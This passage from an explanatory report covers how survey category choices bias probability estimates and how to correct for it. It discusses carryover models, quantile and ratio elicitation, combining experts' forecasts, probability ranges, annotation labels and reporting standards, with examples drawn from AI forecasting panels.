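The correction also fails if people make their answers consistent. A forecaster who has already said 64% for "above 40" and 22% for "above 80" may work out that the range in between should get 42%. The indirect probability of a score above 80 is then 64 − 42 = 22%, the same as the direct answer, so the correction changes nothing. The forecaster's probabilities add up, but the original answers are still biased towards 50%.

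### Correcting for earlier answers as well

Prava and colleagues developed a survey correction that accounts for this problem. They call the influence of earlier answers carryover and distinguish two kinds. In previous response carryover, people give a number close to their last answer. In logical carryover, they calculate an answer from earlier ones, as the forecaster did to get 42%.

A project report on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, explains the general approach. The researchers ask several questions that divide the same quantity in different ways. They then treat each answer as a weighted average of everything that could have influenced it, plus a random error:

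answer = a × belief + b × equal share + c × previous answer + d × answer implied by earlier ones + error

The weights a, b, c and d add up to one. The researchers know the equal share and the earlier answers, so they need to estimate only the beliefs and the weights. They use weighted least squares, which finds the values that bring the predicted answers closest to the actual ones while giving less reliable answers less influence. They then use the estimated beliefs as the corrected probabilities.

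Leaving out carryover from the previous answer can badly distort the estimate of w, the weight on the equal share. Suppose a forecaster believes that a score above 80 has a 10% chance and has just answered 64% to another question. If the weights are 0.6 on the belief, 0.2 on the equal share of 50% and 0.2 on the previous answer, the forecaster will say about 29%. An analyst who considers only the belief and the equal share would estimate w at 0.47, more than twice its true value.

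The researchers applied the method to answers from students and from a broader group of web survey respondents. They found partition dependence and carryover for most questions and most people. Changing the order of the questions, or whether they appeared on the same page, reduced the biases but did not eliminate them.

The corrected probabilities still depend on the model, because nobody can observe the latent beliefs directly. The method also needs more answers than there are unknown beliefs and weights, so the questionnaire is long and repetitive. The method is safest as a sensitivity check. If the stated and corrected probabilities would lead to the same decision, the bias probably doesn't matter for that decision.

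### Asking for scores, cumulative probabilities or ratios

Researchers can elicit a quantity such as a test score without ranges by using quantile elicitation, as LEAP does for most of its questions. They ask forecasters for the score that the system has a 50% chance of exceeding, then for the score that it has a 10% chance of exceeding.

The drawback of giving people probabilities and asking for values is overconfidence. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, cite two studies in which people were less overconfident when researchers gave them values and asked for probabilities instead. According to the Grantome report, an expert's 90% interval, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten, may contain it only half the time. The researchers corrected for this by asking questions with known answers, measuring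 how far each end of the interval was off, and widening later intervals accordingly. In a test on experts' estimates of how well buildings hold heat, the corrected intervals were more accurate. AI forecasters could practise on past benchmark scores, although a correction that works for next year's scores may not work for events decades away.

A form can instead ask for cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of a score above 40 and the chance of a score above 80. But each of these is a yes/no question, so the equal share becomes 50%. With a w of 0.3, forecasters would answer 64% and 22%, which implies 36% for "below 40", 42% for the middle and 22% for "above 80". Their latent beliefs are 30%, 60% and 10%, so these answers put too much probability at the ends. This may partly explain the lower overconfidence, since a pull towards 50% widens a forecast that would otherwise be too narrow,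 but it makes the estimate worse for a rare outcome at one end of the scale.

Another approach avoids asking for probabilities. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* (Baillon, 2008) describes a method for finding events that a person considers interchangeable when betting. If a forecaster doesn't mind whether a prize depends on a score above 55 or a score of 55 or less, each has a probability of 1/2. The researcher then splits the range above 55 in the same way, for example at 70, to get two events with a probability of 1/4 each. This takes many questions, and a mistake in the first split carries over to later ones. The method also assumes that the person's probabilities add up, which partition dependence calls into question.

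Bets are also a quick check on an ordinary quantile forecast. Someone who gives a median of 55 should be equally willing to bet on either side of it. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most experts strongly prefer one side, and are then easy to persuade to move the estimate until they have no preference.

For events with no natural scale, the same review recommends ranking them and then judging how many times likelier one is than another. A forecaster might judge "below 40" three times as likely as "above 80", and "40 to 80" six times as likely. The probability of a score above 80 is then 1 / (1 + 3 + 6) = 10%, and the forecaster never has to divide 100 points among the ranges. The method is less useful for catastrophes, because ratios are hard to judge when one event is thousands of times likelier than another.

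The review also suggests estimating probabilities in steps and avoiding very uneven splits. Suppose forecasters privately think there is a 40% chance of a score above 60, and that a quarter of those scores would be above 80, which implies a 10% chance of a score above 80. With a w of 0.3, they would answer 43% when asked whether the score will be above 60, and 32.5% when asked whether a score above 60 would also be above 80. Multiplying the two gives 14%, which is closer to 10% than the 22% they would give if asked directly whether the score will be above 80.

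### Combining experts who use different categories

Experts may disagree about which categories are useful. When forecasting a test score, one may think about what a system needs to replace junior programmers, and another about how quickly earlier scores rose. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* (Bordley, 2009) argues that forcing both into the same categories can make their answers less informative. Its method lets experts use different partitions, and the person who needs the forecast uses the experts' answers as evidence to update their own probability.

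When experts judge different ranges, the average of their answers can depend as much on the client who combines them as on the experts. Suppose one expert uses the three-range form and gives "above 80" a 10% chance. Another judges only whether the score will be above 60 and says 60%. The second expert has given no probability for "above 80", so the client has to estimate one. If the client thinks a quarter of the scores above 60 would also be above 80, the second expert's answer implies 15%, and the average is 12.5%. If the client thinks half would be, the answer implies 30%, and the average is 20%.

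*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* describes a related method for combining forecasts from experts who judge only the events they feel comfortable with, and whose probabilities may be inconsistent. The method is almost as simple as averaging and was competitive with other methods on real forecasting data. It would suit an AI evaluation panel whose members know about different risks.

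Neither approach removes the bias towards equal shares from an individual's answers. If experts choose different categories, some of their errors may cancel out, but the errors will probably remain if the experts all learned the subject from the same taxonomy.

### Allowing a range of probabilities

People who are unsure can give a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single number. The form then takes two answers per event, and respondents need an explanation of what the limits mean.

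Probability ranges are still partition dependent, as Smithson and Segale showed in two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*. When the wording suggested one partition but another was correct, some people widened their range to cover both. Someone torn between three and five equally likely outcomes, for example, might answer "20% to 33%". A wide range can therefore be a sign that the categories confused people, which a single number would hide.

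But a range can also miss the latent belief. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks the probability of a score above 80 is 5% to 15%. If both limits move towards the equal share of 33% with a w of 0.3, the reported range is 13.5% to 20.5%. A reader would probably assume that this range allowed for the forecaster's uncertainty, yet it leaves out 10%, the middle of the forecaster's private range.

Accuracy is also harder to reward when people give ranges. For single probabilities, researchers can use a scoring rule that gives honest answers the highest score on average. Statisticians have proved that no continuous rule that gives each answer a single score can strictly reward honest ranges.

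### Labels and priorities

Annotators who consider two labels reasonable should be able to give both, since forcing them to choose one can lead developers to pick the wrong automated judge. The form should distinguish "this reply is both harassment and a threat" from "this reply is either harassment or safe", which expresses doubt about whether there is any harm. If annotators can only tick boxes, both answers are recorded as two ticked boxes. A developer could add a question about whether "safe" would also be a reasonable label, and report separately the shares of replies that annotators considered only harmful and possibly harmful.

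In the fault-tree experiments, people put too little into a vague "all other problems" branch, so adding "other" to the end of a list achieves little by itself. Designers can use a more specific label, such as "a harm that is not listed above", and add a text box where annotators describe the harm. Someone then has to read these descriptions and create a new category when the same harm keeps appearing. Otherwise, annotators may learn that "other" is a quick way to deal with difficult items.

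Developers can check whether the categories affect the results by randomly giving some people split categories and others merged ones. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) describes this kind of comparison in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Local residents and university students weighted the same objectives, grouped in different ways. Similarly, an organisation that sets AI priorities could show "misuse" as one item to half of its panel and as three items to the other half.

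If the answers differ, the linear mixture can correct priorities as it does probabilities. Clemen's chapter describes a study by Jacobi and Hobbs at an electricity company that was comparing plans for new power plants. They tested four models of how grouping affected the weights people gave to environmental and economic objectives. In the best model, the weights people gave were a weighted average of equal weights and their "true" weights.

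The correction assumes that people have true weights to recover. Clemen points out that in unfamiliar situations, people may form their preferences while answering, guided by the questions. Someone who has never compared the importance of AI welfare and election interference may have no prior view to recover. In that case, it makes more sense to show the panel how its totals change between versions and let the members discuss which grouping reflects what they care about.

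### Warnings, incentives and group discussion

Many elicitations begin with a training session that warns experts about common biases. This takes little effort and is probably harmless, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent partition dependence. The students in the financial aid study knew that the income ranges were arbitrary and followed them anyway, and leading decision analysts showed the bias in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that training against overconfidence has had limited success too. They consider the tendency to give all events similar probabilities difficult to correct, but subadditivity easy to correct, because an analyst can show people that the parts must add up to the whole. With partition dependence, an analyst has no such error to point to when a person has seen only one form.

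Financial incentives have a mixed record. The effect persisted in prediction markets despite the money at stake, and Suleymanov cites research that found it in the choices of professional options traders. Paying people to be consistent reduced preference reversals, but it could have an unwanted effect here because a forecaster can earn the reward by reporting 15% on both forms. Rewards for accuracy are better in principle, but the organiser must wait for the outcome before paying, and no one could be paid if the outcome were human extinction.

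Group discussion helps when one member has thought of something the others missed. It is less likely to remove an error that everyone shares, such as a pull towards the same printed categories. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also warn that groups can anchor on the first estimate they hear and become more extreme or overconfident while trying to agree. They describe a safer procedure from a nuclear power plant study, in which experts discussed the problem, studied it separately, and met again to compare their approaches without revealing their probabilities. Analysts then interviewed each expert alone, displayed the results, and let the experts revise their answers after discussing the disagreements. The final figure was an average, and the experts were not pressed to reach a consensus. This procedure preserves differences of opinion, but if every interview used the same three ranges, the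 average would still depend on them.

### Why fewer categories is not the aim

Using as few categories as possible to prevent splitting can still distort people's judgments. A yes/no question can inflate the probability people assign to a rare event more than a longer list would, and a short list can leave out possibilities they would have taken seriously if they had thought of them.

Experts and non-experts both tend to think of only a few of the possible explanations for a problem. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite evidence that people are then too confident that their list is complete. They recommend asking for missing events, including extreme or unusual ones, and having group members write down ideas separately before sharing them, since this produces more varied and better ideas than ordinary brainstorming. For an AI accident, the list might include a power failure that disables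 the backup system, or an operator who trusts a wrong alarm. Someone who raises their estimate after reading the list may be correcting an oversight. In that case, a formula that treats the whole increase as bias would remove a real improvement.

Designers can get most of the benefit of a detailed list by using it only to remind people of possible outcomes and collecting their answers on a separate list. Everyone first reads the same list and adds any outcomes that are missing. They then give probabilities for a few broad categories, or answer on one of several randomly assigned forms that use different categories. Since everyone has seen the same reminders, a difference in answers between forms is more likely to come from the categories.

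Experts can also help choose the categories. In a card-sorting exercise, they group cards labeled with AI terms, add cards for anything missing, and explain their choices. This can reveal before the survey that two specialists use the same word for different risks. The resulting categories are easier to understand, but judgments can still be pulled toward an equal share for each one, and a different group of experts might have sorted the cards differently.

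### What to report

None of these methods can recover a latent belief with certainty, so readers need enough information to judge how much the categories could matter. A published result should include:

- **The exact categories**, with their definitions, their order, any catch-all category, and the instructions about choosing one answer or several.
- **The equal-share baseline** for each main result. In the software test, this is 33% for "above 80" on the three-range form and 20% on the five-range form. If a result combines several categories, the baseline is the sum of their shares.
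- **Who chose the categories and why**, for example to match an earlier survey or a legal definition, and what respondents knew about this.
- **The result under one alternative partition**, with the number of people who answered each version and whether the researchers assigned them at random. If there was no alternative version, the report should state that.
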